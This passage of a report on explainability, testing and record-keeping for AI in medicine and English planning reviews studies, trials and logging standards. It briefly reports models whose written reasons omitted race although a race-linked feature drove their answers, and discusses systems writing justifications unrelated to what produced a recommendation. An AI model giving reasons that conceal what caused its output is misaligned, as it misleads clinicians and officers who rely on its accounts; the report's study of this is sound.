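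In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) grouped 8,617 hospital discharge summaries by main diagnosis into 17 broad categories, such as circulatory disease. They found matching features in all eleven open models they tested. In models from the Qwen family, the best single feature separated a category's notes from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92. These features responded more to the patient's situation than to the name of a disease. Of ten features that activated on full notes, only two or three also activated on the diagnosis alone.

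Strengthening the features gave the Qwen models one or two more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. Clinicians also compared answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them, and in the cases where feature strength differed most, it predicted their preference 76% of the time. But the categories are so broad that a doctor who saw the circulatory feature activate would not learn why the model suggested heart failure instead of a clot.

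Similar work on scans is at an earlier stage. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images. With one image model, ten features kept 87.8% of the AUC for recognising anatomy, which fell from 0.907 to about 0.80. The percentage overstates the performance retained, because guessing scores 0.5. The images showed only normal anatomy, and another AI model named the features. *MedSAE* (2025), which applies the method to a chest X-ray model, also relies on automatic names and calls for medical experts to check them.

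The method has already helped researchers find and reduce a fault. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, reworded questions about chest X-rays without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung". The share of answers that flipped between yes and no ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models. In MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, the researchers found a feature that responded to how a question was framed. Suppressing it reduced flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

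Consistency alone would have been a poor target. A larger version of MedGemma changed its answers less often, but 85% of the answers stayed the same when a blank image replaced the X-ray.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature in two small Google models that activated on the words "African American" and on mentions of cocaine and prison. They strengthened it while the models judged from hospital notes whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a feature for white patients made little difference. The models also wrote out their reasons, none of which mentioned race. In one case, the model cited the patient's stress and anxiety. A doctor who read only that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race had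 affected the answer.

Finding a fault this way does not guarantee that it can be fixed. Switching the feature off reduced stereotypes when the models generated fictional patients, but was much less reliable when they assessed real notes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that flagged only 65 of 144 cases needing urgent care, although a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers could separate urgent from harmless cases almost perfectly (AUC 0.982). Strengthening features linked to danger corrected none of the 79 missed cases. The best alternative corrected 19 but made 4 correct answers wrong.

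Both halves of this result need caution. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that only distinguished doctors' text from patients' messages would score about 0.83, so the model may encode less about danger than 0.982 suggests. The autoencoder was also not very sparse, with about 1,455 of its 16,384 features active at a time, compared with about 77 in the similarly sized one that Sadanandan and Behzadan used. It may not have separated the concepts well enough for steering.

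### Reasons and causes in planning

Some planning researchers claim more for written reasoning. In *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI*, Yang, Li and Biljecki (2025) argue that systems which learn patterns from past decisions cannot support planning decisions on their own. Such a system may learn that poorer districts get fewer parks and recommend fewer parks there. They say planning needs systems that can apply principles such as equity, satisfy every binding rule and give the public reasons. They think language models can do this if they reason in words, look up regulations and pass the rules to separate checking software.

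They describe the task as choosing the proposal p with the highest value of

w1·o1(p) + w2·o2(p) + ... + wn·on(p)

from those that satisfy every binding rule. Each o scores the proposal on an aim, such as equity or sustainability, and each w is the weight that the people involved give to that aim. The system must also supply a chain of reasoning that is valid, complete and traceable to the evidence. For a new clinic, it would discard sites that break a zoning rule, score the rest, and write out how the recommended site follows from the rules and weights.

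Visible weights are an advantage because residents can see when a plan puts traffic ahead of green space, and can object. But Yang and colleagues offer an argument and a design without testing whether language models can meet these standards. Their promise of "zero violations" depends on the checking software, which cannot settle matters of judgement such as whether a wall is overbearing.

The formula doesn't require the written reasoning to be what produced the proposal. A system could pick a site in some other way and then write a valid, complete argument for it. Such an argument justifies the decision by giving good reasons for it, but doesn't explain what caused it. Lim and colleagues give the example of someone who reports a coworker for stealing office supplies. The theft justifies the report, but the person made it because they dislike the coworker.

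The cause of a recommendation may also fail to justify it. Lim and colleagues imagine a system that recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. They suggest that badminton may be a sign of an active life, which the doctor could then discuss with the patient. This seems to give the explanation too much credit, because the doctor has supplied the sensible reason and the model may only have picked up a quirk in its data.

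Some philosophers have proposed a second AI model that would supply justifications for the first one's advice. Lim and colleagues compare it to a brilliant speaker whom a doctor hires to defend every decision, good or bad. Readers would soon learn to discount the justifications, or be misled by them. Professionals can be misled too. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed. A better second model would point out bad advice instead of defending it. Lim and colleagues ask why such a model, if it could also predict accurately, should not replace the first.

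Justifications are more useful in planning than this comparison suggests, because an officer can check each step against the policy and the drawings. If the argument holds, the officer can adopt it, and how the software produced it matters less. The actual reason for a recommendation still matters to anyone judging the tool as a whole. Suppose the tool recommends refusing extensions on one street mainly because the council refused earlier ones there. One draft might cite overlooking and the next loss of light. Each argument might look reasonable, so an officer who checked them one at a time could miss the pattern.

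### Explanations as safety evidence in the NHS

Software suppliers and healthcare organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS) already keep safety documents under two standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. The documents include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what is being done about it, and a safety case, which presents the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards predate the current wave of AI and do not specify what evidence about a model's reasoning the documents should contain.

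*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to NHS clinical safety paperwork through a five-checkpoint framework, the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the framework is not NHS policy.

| Checkpoint | Evidence from explanations | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | Which inputs matter most across many patients | Hazard log |
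| Testing the model | Whether explanations of single cases make clinical sense | Risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Approval for use | How the findings bear on the remaining risks | Safety case |
| Monitoring in use | Whether the important inputs change over time | Monitoring reports |

Gigiu works through a simulated sepsis model. SHAP values averaged over many patients show that it relies heavily on age and white blood cell count, and very little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety team records the hazard that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers add data and retrain it, then use LIME to check individual predictions, and clinicians review examples of what would have changed the result. Once in use, the model is audited regularly for shifts in the inputs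 it relies on.

Gigiu also wants explanations to suit their readers, with a simple display for clinicians, a detailed record for safety officers and technical diagnostics for developers. Participants in the MHRA workshop had similar ideas, and warned that too much detail could reduce a clinician's confidence while too little could encourage blind trust. Some were uneasy about SHAP and LIME because these methods rely on models that themselves need explaining. The AI Airlock, the regulator's programme for trying out medical AI, has since completed a second phase with seven candidates, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

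Because SHAP and LIME can give different results with different samples, Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and keeps the usual tests of performance and bias. The framework is untested in live NHS services.

The simulated case suggests that explanations are most useful when they look wrong. If SHAP gives lactate little credit, the model might be neglecting it, few patients might have had the test, or SHAP might have given some of the credit to a related measurement. A safety officer can investigate by running the model on patients whose main sign of sepsis was raised lactate. If the chart matches medical expectations, nobody has a reason to run this check, even if the model misses those patients.

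## The view that tested results matter more than explanations

A safety officer who sees an odd SHAP chart and then runs the model on patients with raised lactate uses the chart only to choose a test, and relies on the result. Some philosophers and doctors want hospitals to put test results first and choose whichever tool helps patients most in careful trials, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

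### Treatments nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and tissue around it, because in theory taking out more tissue would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

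London thinks doctors should trust tested results over explanations where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine. A hospital that rejects a more accurate tool because it is opaque will leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this phrase to dispute it.

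If an opaque model finds 85 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 80, choosing the readable one means five more people miss an early diagnosis. This argument for the opaque model depends on such a gap in accuracy, but Rudin's evidence suggests that the gap is often small for hospital records. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

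London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death. In London's view, the problem was that nobody had tested the model for deciding whom to send home. London would approve each model only for the decisions on which it has passed a test, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how anyone would have noticed the danger, because the faulty model did well on the old records. A trial that sent low-risk patients home could have exposed the fault, but only through extra deaths among people with asthma. Researchers who could read the rule found the problem before anyone came to harm. That is a good reason to inspect a model, where possible, before testing it on patients.

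### Trusting a process with a good record

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanation methods can deliver the benefits people expect in decisions about individual patients, such as trust among staff, insight into the model's decision and less bias. They recommend thorough validation instead and oppose making explanations a condition of clinical use.

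A heat map might highlight an area of a breast scan where a radiologist sees only harmless tissue. It shows the radiologist where the model found its evidence, but not whether to believe the model. It would be more useful to know how often the model was right in earlier disagreements of this kind. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations across many cases. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of Ghassemi's talks, explanations can help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

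A more philosophical argument comes from Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Suppose a second program explains a black box. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as hard to follow, so the problem has only moved. They propose *computational reliabilism*, the idea that people may believe a system's results if a reliable process produced them. For software that calculates chemotherapy doses, evidence of reliability would come from four places:

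- checks of the software against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether its results depend on quirks of the model
- the record of successes and failures with such systems
- the judgement of experts in the field

The argument about second programs applies to post-hoc explanations, but not to Rudin's readable models, which need no second program. It may not even rule out post-hoc explanations, because researchers could test an explanation method and trust it if it had a good record. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) also points out an inconsistency in Durán and Jongsma's article, which says that reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere calls transparency necessary for establishing reliability.

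### What the tests involve

A model that performs well at the hospital that developed it may not do so at another with different scanners, patients and record-keeping. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading mammograms on its own. But the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 0.73 to 0.96. Neither the year nor the design of the studies explains the spread, so a screening programme has to test the software on its own scans. The widely used Epic Sepsis Model caught only 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

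AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a developer doubled every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who relied on the numbers would treat too many people. Testers therefore also check *calibration*, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. Of the patients given a 10% risk of sepsis, about 10% should develop it.

They need to check this for separate groups of patients too, as these invented figures show.

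| Patients given a 10% risk | Number | Developed sepsis | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 64 | 8% |
| Group B | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated overall, yet it predicts little more than half of group B's true risk. If alerts start at a predicted risk of 15%, staff will get none for the 200 patients in this group. A hospital can discover this from predictions and outcomes alone. Even Lim and colleagues, who want transparent models, accept that a hospital can test an opaque one for reliability and fairness. But the hospital can only compare groups that are recorded in its data.

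An accurate model may still not help patients. Hatherley and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on how doctors respond, and doctors may ignore advice they don't understand. Buijsman makes a similar point about people who follow a system too readily or not enough. These objections are strong against relying on accuracy figures but much weaker against trials. A randomised trial compares patients treated with and without the tool, so its results include the effects of how doctors use the advice. London calls for such trials, with outcomes that matter to patients.

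After launch, staff need to repeat the checks on calibration and patient groups to watch for drift. Treatment complicates these checks because, if an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may appear in the records as a false alarm.

### Trials in breast screening and sepsis

The MASAI trial, described in the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

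The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet*. The table combines figures from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the medical reference service Epocrates and an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

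| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was not worse by more than a set margin, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

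The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening, so most of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until then. Finding them early may save lives, and the position paper takes this view because most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm. Death rates would help settle the question, but no trial of AI in breast screening has reported them yet.

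The MASAI results give a health service good reason to use this software as the trial did, even without an explanation of how it scores a scan. They don't support leaving radiologists out, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

The evidence for sepsis alerts is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in a Thai hospital that compared 256 sepsis patients treated with AI alerts and 318 treated without them. In the alert group, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the other group, but the median wait was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. The change in care was modest although the model's predictions were very good, with an AUC of 0.93. Another review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, includes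 one randomised study in which sepsis monitoring lowered mortality and another in which it made no material difference.

Many tools have never been tested this way. Only 3 of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened when hospitals used the alerts. The others reported only how well the models predicted. A hospital that applied London's standard would have to reject a lot of software, whether or not people can interpret it.

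### Exceptions, updates and values

Trial results are averages, but a doctor has to decide how to treat a particular patient. A model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about some patients, and the doctor can't tell from its record which ones. Lim and colleagues expect the model's reasons to help doctors identify them.

Supporters of testing can reply that doctors also override good advice, and that only a test can show whether explanations lead to better overrides. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* proposes testing this by giving people the same AI predictions with and without explanations, and counting how often they accept good advice and reject bad advice. A hospital would then treat explanations like any other feature of the tool and keep them if they improve decisions.

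Updates are harder to deal with. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change. MASAI's final results were published more than four years after the first participants enrolled, and by then the trial's software, Transpara 1.7, had a successor. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past scans. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update looks harmless and probably helpful, but nobody has tested how radiologists would work with it in a trial like MASAI. Requiring a new trial for every version would keep better software from patients for years. Testing the new version on stored scans and then monitoring it closely seems a reasonable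 compromise for a small update, but much less so for a new kind of model.

A model can also become outdated as circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that learns to diagnose more serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. The factory closes, but the model still treats living in that postcode as a sign of higher risk. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have become dangerous, and the records don't show the mistake because nobody can know how a removed tumour would have developed. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would expose the overtreatment. Someone who could interpret the model might also notice that it relies on the postcode.

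Patients may be owed reasons as well as good results. Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop an infection, two doctors who both put safety first may still act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other, to spare the baby the side effects, waits for symptoms. Véliz and colleagues add that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain hidden judgements about how much pain a longer life is worth. Durán and Jongsma want software to offer several treatments with their risks, so that the doctor and patient can discuss the options without understanding the algorithm. This should help, as long as the software doesn't leave out the option the patient would prefer.

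### What the citizens' juries preferred

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI should give explanations if this made it less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, and met for five days. For each of four scenarios, the jurors heard from experts, discussed the options in small groups and then voted. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how many of the 36 jurors chose each kind of system.

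| Scenario | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One group remarked, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". This remark applies better to patients who receive a kidney than to those who don't. In the scenarios about jobs and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations that would help people do better next time and help others find bias.

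The set-up may have exaggerated this contrast. The health witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. The organisers also built in the trade-off and set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 participants still thought an explanation at least fairly important, so preferring accuracy did not mean being indifferent to reasons. Van der Veer and colleagues also mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though it did not ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

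### Can a planning decision pass a test?

The juries did not discuss planning, but their reasoning about recruitment is relevant to it. Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. There is often no single right answer about whether to allow a rear extension either.

Buijsman compares the case for accuracy to a common view of criminal trials, that a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. This view makes sense because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. A diagnosis is similar, since a biopsy or the course of the illness can often confirm it. There is usually no such way to confirm a council's view that an extension would be overbearing, so the decision depends on its reasons, which the law often requires the council to give.

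Much of the work that leads up to the decision can still be scored.

| Planning task | What testers can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Checking that an application is complete | The published list of required documents |
| Finding the policies that apply | A list agreed by experienced officers |
| Sorting public comments by policy | A sample that officers have sorted by hand |
| Digitising a boundary | The original map |
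| Forecasting traffic from a new estate | Traffic counts after people move in |
| Deciding whether harm to a neighbour outweighs the benefits | Only other people's judgements |

For policy searches, testers should count missed policies separately from irrelevant ones. Officers most need to know how often a tool misses relevant policies, because they can delete an irrelevant suggestion in seconds but may never notice a missing one. A single accuracy figure, such as the one Leeds reported for its tool, does not show this.

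A developer could score the final judgement by how often it agrees with past decisions, but a tool would then score well by repeating a council's habitual mistakes. Appeal decisions are a poor substitute because in England applicants can appeal but neighbours cannot, so inspectors mostly see refusals and rarely see wrongly approved extensions.

Reasons also matter to people who want to challenge a decision. As Buijsman notes, someone can accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning. A homeowner may agree that the extension is 5 metres deep but dispute that this harms the neighbour's outlook. They can't challenge the reasoning if they know only that the tool agrees with officers 95% of the time.

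Buijsman would allow opaque AI in such decisions if a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI's inner workings, and so would avoid systems whose output is close to being the decision itself. By this standard, an opaque tool that finds policies is acceptable if it passes its tests, because the officer can read and apply the policies. PlanAssist's recommendation to approve or refuse is more doubtful, because the officer may end up defending a conclusion that the software produced first.

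Even where tests can't confirm that a system's judgement is good, they can still reveal faults in it. A council could submit the same planning application twice, changing only the applicant's name or the order of the neighbours' comments. If the recommendation changed, the council would know something was wrong without having to decide which answer was right.

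## The view that every decision should leave a record from which it can be reconstructed

A test like this can reveal that a planning tool has a fault, but not whether the fault affected the decision on a particular house. To find that out, someone has to know what the software received and produced for that house. Supporters of traceability therefore want hospitals and councils to keep a record of every decision that AI contributes to. The model doesn't have to be readable, because a hospital can store the same things for a large neural network as for a short sum: the measurements that went in, the version that ran, the score that came out and what the nurse did next.

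### What the records are for

Suppose a patient on the ward dies of sepsis. The model may have missed the signs, or a blood result may have arrived too late for the model to use. The hospital may have set the alert threshold too high, or a nurse may have dismissed a correct alert. Each explanation makes a different person or organisation responsible and calls for a different remedy. An investigator with a record of the times, values and scores can soon rule out some of these explanations. Without that record, the inquiry depends on what staff remember about one alert among the dozens they saw that week.

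Records also help people judge whether a complaint or appeal is worth making. A neighbour may believe the council ignored her objection. If the council has kept her letter, the software's summary and the officer's edits, it can check whether the summary left out her main point. A homeowner whose application was refused because of a drawing they had already replaced has a much better case than one who simply disagrees with the officer.

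When a version of the software turns out to be faulty, the hospital has to find everyone it affected. For example, an update might stop the sepsis software from reading lactate results from one of the hospital's two laboratories, so that it fills in a normal value instead. By the time the hospital discovers this five weeks later, the software might have scored 6,000 patients. If each record includes the version number and marks the values that the software filled in, a search might find 900 patients with a lactate result that the software never used. Staff could then recalculate those scores and find, say, 40 patients who should have had an alert. Without these two fields, they would have to check all 6,000 sets of notes. A council would face the same task if it learned that a digitised conservation-area boundary was wrong.

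Overrides can help developers improve the tool. If nurses dismiss 60 alerts for patients who have just had surgery, and only one of them develops sepsis, the model is probably misclassifying the normal after-effects of surgery as infection. If officers delete the same parking policy from most drafts, the supplier can look for a fault in the policy search. But an officer who accepts a bad suggestion leaves no override, so overrides reveal only the errors that somebody noticed.

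A record does not help the patient whom the software is failing at the time. Rudin could fairly object that a readable model might have prevented a death that the record only helps to explain. But hospitals need records for readable models too, as the earlier example of the overwritten scores shows.

### The contents of a decision record

The table shows an invented record for each of the two running examples. The sepsis model from earlier predicts a risk of 15% for a patient with a fast heart rate alone and 55% for one who also has raised lactate. It raises an alert when the risk is above 30%. The home extension has two storeys, and its owner has submitted a revised drawing.

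| Field | Sepsis alert | Home extension |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | One patient, scored at 02:00 and 03:30 on 12 March | One application, with a draft produced on 4 March |
| Inputs the software used | 02:00: heart rate 118, no lactate result. 03:30: heart rate 121, lactate 3.8 | Drawing A, which has an upstairs side window, and a neighbour's letter |
| Changes to the inputs | At 02:00, software filled in a normal lactate | Software removed names and phone numbers |
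| Origin of the data | Nurse took the blood at 01:55, and the result arrived at 03:25 | Drawing B, without the window, arrived on 2 March. Policies come from the 2023 local plan |
| Version and settings | Model 4.1, alert above 30% | Language model, instructions and policy index, each with a version number |
| Output | 15%, no alert; then 55%, alert | Draft objects that the side window overlooks the neighbour |
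| What the person saw | Alert with the score and both measurements, on screen from 03:31 | The draft, with a link to drawing A |
| What the person did | Nurse opened the alert at 03:40 and called a doctor | Officer deleted the objection and wrote a new one about the wall |
| Reasons | "Lactate up, patient drowsy" | "No window in drawing B. On site, wall would dominate the kitchen window" |
| Final act | Doctor gave antibiotics at 04:15 | Senior officer refused permission on 20 March |
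| Later events | Laboratory confirmed an infection on 14 March | Owner appealed |

The family in the earlier example wanted to know whether there was a warning at two in the morning. The record shows that the software predicted a risk of 15% and raised no alert, because the lactate result had not arrived. Recalculating the score from notes that list the result under 01:55 would give 55%, and the ward would appear to have ignored a warning that nobody received. A record therefore needs to include both when staff took each measurement and when the software could use it.

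The record also shows that the software treated a pending test as though it had come back normal. The family might not think to ask about this design choice, but the hospital can now ask the supplier whether it was a good one.

The record should have separate fields for what the software produced and what the person saw, because an alert can reach no one, for instance if it goes to a nurse who has finished a shift. In the planning case, the record shows that the draft relied on drawing A two days after drawing B arrived. The officer noticed this, so the refusal does not depend on the missing window.

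Measurements and scores are small enough to store easily. A hospital that scored 500 patients every 15 minutes would create 48,000 records a day. At 2 kilobytes each, a year's records would take up about 35 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Planning drawings take up far more space, but councils already keep them.

### Following data back to its source

The decision record starts when the software runs, so it needs a link to the history of the data. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes PROV, a general model for such histories. PROV describes a history using three kinds of item. An *entity* is a thing, such as a map, a dataset or a draft. An *activity* uses entities and produces new ones. An *agent* is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for the activity.

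Applied to a conservation-area boundary that ended up a few metres off, the model might give this history.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitising | Scanned paper map | Boundary file, version 1 | Extract, with an officer checking |
| Checking constraints | Boundary file, version 1; site address | List of constraints, without the conservation area | Planning tool |
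| Drafting | List of constraints; drawings; policies | Draft report | Planning tool |
| Deciding | Draft report; drawings; notes from the site visit | Officer's report and decision | Planning officer |

An investigator can work back from the decision through the table to the scanned map and find the mistake. Once the council knows that version 1 of the boundary file is wrong, it can search forward for every decision that used it.

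Hospitals can store similar histories in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health data. FHIR's Provenance format, based on the W3C model, attaches to an item in a patient's record, such as a risk score, and shows who or what created it, when, and from which other items. A separate format, AuditEvent, describes an event in the system, such as a nurse opening an alert or a program reading a blood result. For the patient above, Provenance could link the 03:30 score to the lactate result, and AuditEvent could show that the nurse opened the alert at 03:40. But these formats are useful only if a hospital's software fills them in, and many of the fields are optional.

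England is only now getting a standard record of planning decisions. MHCLG Digital's *Building a data model for planning decisions* (2026) lists fields for the decision date, the conditions, and whether an officer, a committee or the Planning Inspectorate decided. In January 2026, the team was still working on a log of the steps leading to each decision, such as consultation periods. MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) announces a consultation, open until 30 December, on making a data standard compulsory for planning applications. The standard would cover what applicants submit and what councils decide, and the resulting data would go into a national dataset.

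None of the fields described in the two posts records whether AI took part in the decision or which version ran. Adding fields for both would let researchers compare approval rates with and without an AI tool across the country, and would help councils trace the effects of a faulty version. Adding them now would be much cheaper than adding them after every software supplier has built its systems around the standard.

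### Making changes to the log visible

After a patient's death, a hospital or its supplier may have a motive to alter the log. *Tamper-evident* logs make this easier to detect. They rely on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if a single character of the text changes. Each entry's code depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

code n = H(code n−1, entry n)

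If someone later changes the 02:00 score from 15% to 10%, the code for that entry and every code after it will no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later codes, so the hospital should regularly send the latest code to an outside body. A changed log would then not match the code the outside body holds.

Alu and Oluwadare, in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose building such a log into a clinical assistant based on a language model. The assistant would search a curated library in which every item is labelled with its authors, date and strength of evidence. It would cite the exact section and version of each guideline it used, and a separate module would log the patient data, the retrieved passages and the steps to the answer. The design has not been prototyped. Its aim of confining the model to the retrieved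 passages looks optimistic, because instructing the model to use only those passages does not remove what it learned in training.

Some designers would store the log on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries nobody can alter or delete. Alu and Oluwadare warn that public blockchains may be too slow for clinical work, and prefer ledgers that only approved organisations can join, with some data stored elsewhere. Because a hospital may later have to delete health records, it can put only the codes on the ledger and keep the records in an ordinary database.

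A hash function cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software logs the time it sent an alert as the time the nurse saw it, the chain of codes will preserve the mistake.

### Passports for models

A decision record might state that model 4.1 produced the score, but an investigator also needs to know what model 4.1 was. Developers often describe their models in *model cards*, short documents that cover a model's purpose, performance and limits. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) objects that people usually fill in the cards by hand after the work is over, and that the cards don't let a hospital verify that the model it is running is the one described.

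Their alternative collects the information automatically during development. It records where the data came from, how developers changed it, the training settings and the test results, and it gives each model a digital identity that others can verify. The team tested its software on a model that outlines prostate lesions on MRI scans, using data from more than 14,300 patients. The passport should also document who prepared the data. Radiologists marked the lesions by hand, and their experience can affect the quality of the markings and therefore the model's performance.

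To limit the amount of data, the passport describes only the model the developers finally chose and omits the other training runs. If developers try 50 equally good versions and pick the one that scores highest on a set of patients, its score is probably partly luck. An auditor can't allow for this without knowing how many versions they tried.

Sinaci, Postaci and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI*, developed a similar passport for heart failure tools. It follows a model through study definition, data preparation, training and testing, and deployment, then compiles the results into a digitally signed document. Clinicians, developers and regulators can each get a version with the level of detail they need. A log records who created, changed or deleted each item. Consulting 21 people, including patient representatives, at a workshop in Lisbon helped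 the team simplify the documents.

This log tracks changes to the documentation, and the items that Sinaci and colleagues list do not include predictions for individual patients. An investigator could use the passport to find out which patients the developers trained model 4.1 on, but not what score the model gave on 12 March. The hospital has to keep the scores itself and link them to the passport by version number. Integration with FHIR could help with this, but Sinaci and colleagues leave it for future work.

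### Xylo Core in Leeds

Leeds City Council explains how Xylo Core produces the suggestions that go into its log. When an officer opens a case, the software extracts the text of the application documents and removes names, email addresses and phone numbers. It then searches an index of planning documents for policies and constraints that may apply. It sends the results and the cleaned text to a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which returns checks, suggested policies and draft text. Each suggestion comes with sources and a reason. The officer can edit or reject any suggestion, and has to accept each paragraph deliberately.

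The tool does not assess the merits of a proposal, so the log contains no recommendation to approve or refuse. If someone makes a freedom of information request or challenges a decision in court, the council can produce a record of the officer's actions and the tool's sources and reasons.

Leeds has published the identifiers of the three language models. Two include a release date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, but gemini-2.5-pro does not, so the log would look the same if Google changed the model it provides under that name. The supplier also keeps reviewing which model should handle which task. The log therefore has to identify the model that produced each suggestion, and should preferably also identify the version of the instructions it received.

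Leeds and the supplier planned to synchronise the pilot version of Xylo Core with the council's document system, but had not yet done so when the council described the tool in November 2025. A revised drawing could therefore reach the council's files without reaching Xylo Core. The log would then accurately record advice about an outdated drawing, and an investigator could notice this only by comparing the log with the council's files.

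### PlanAssist

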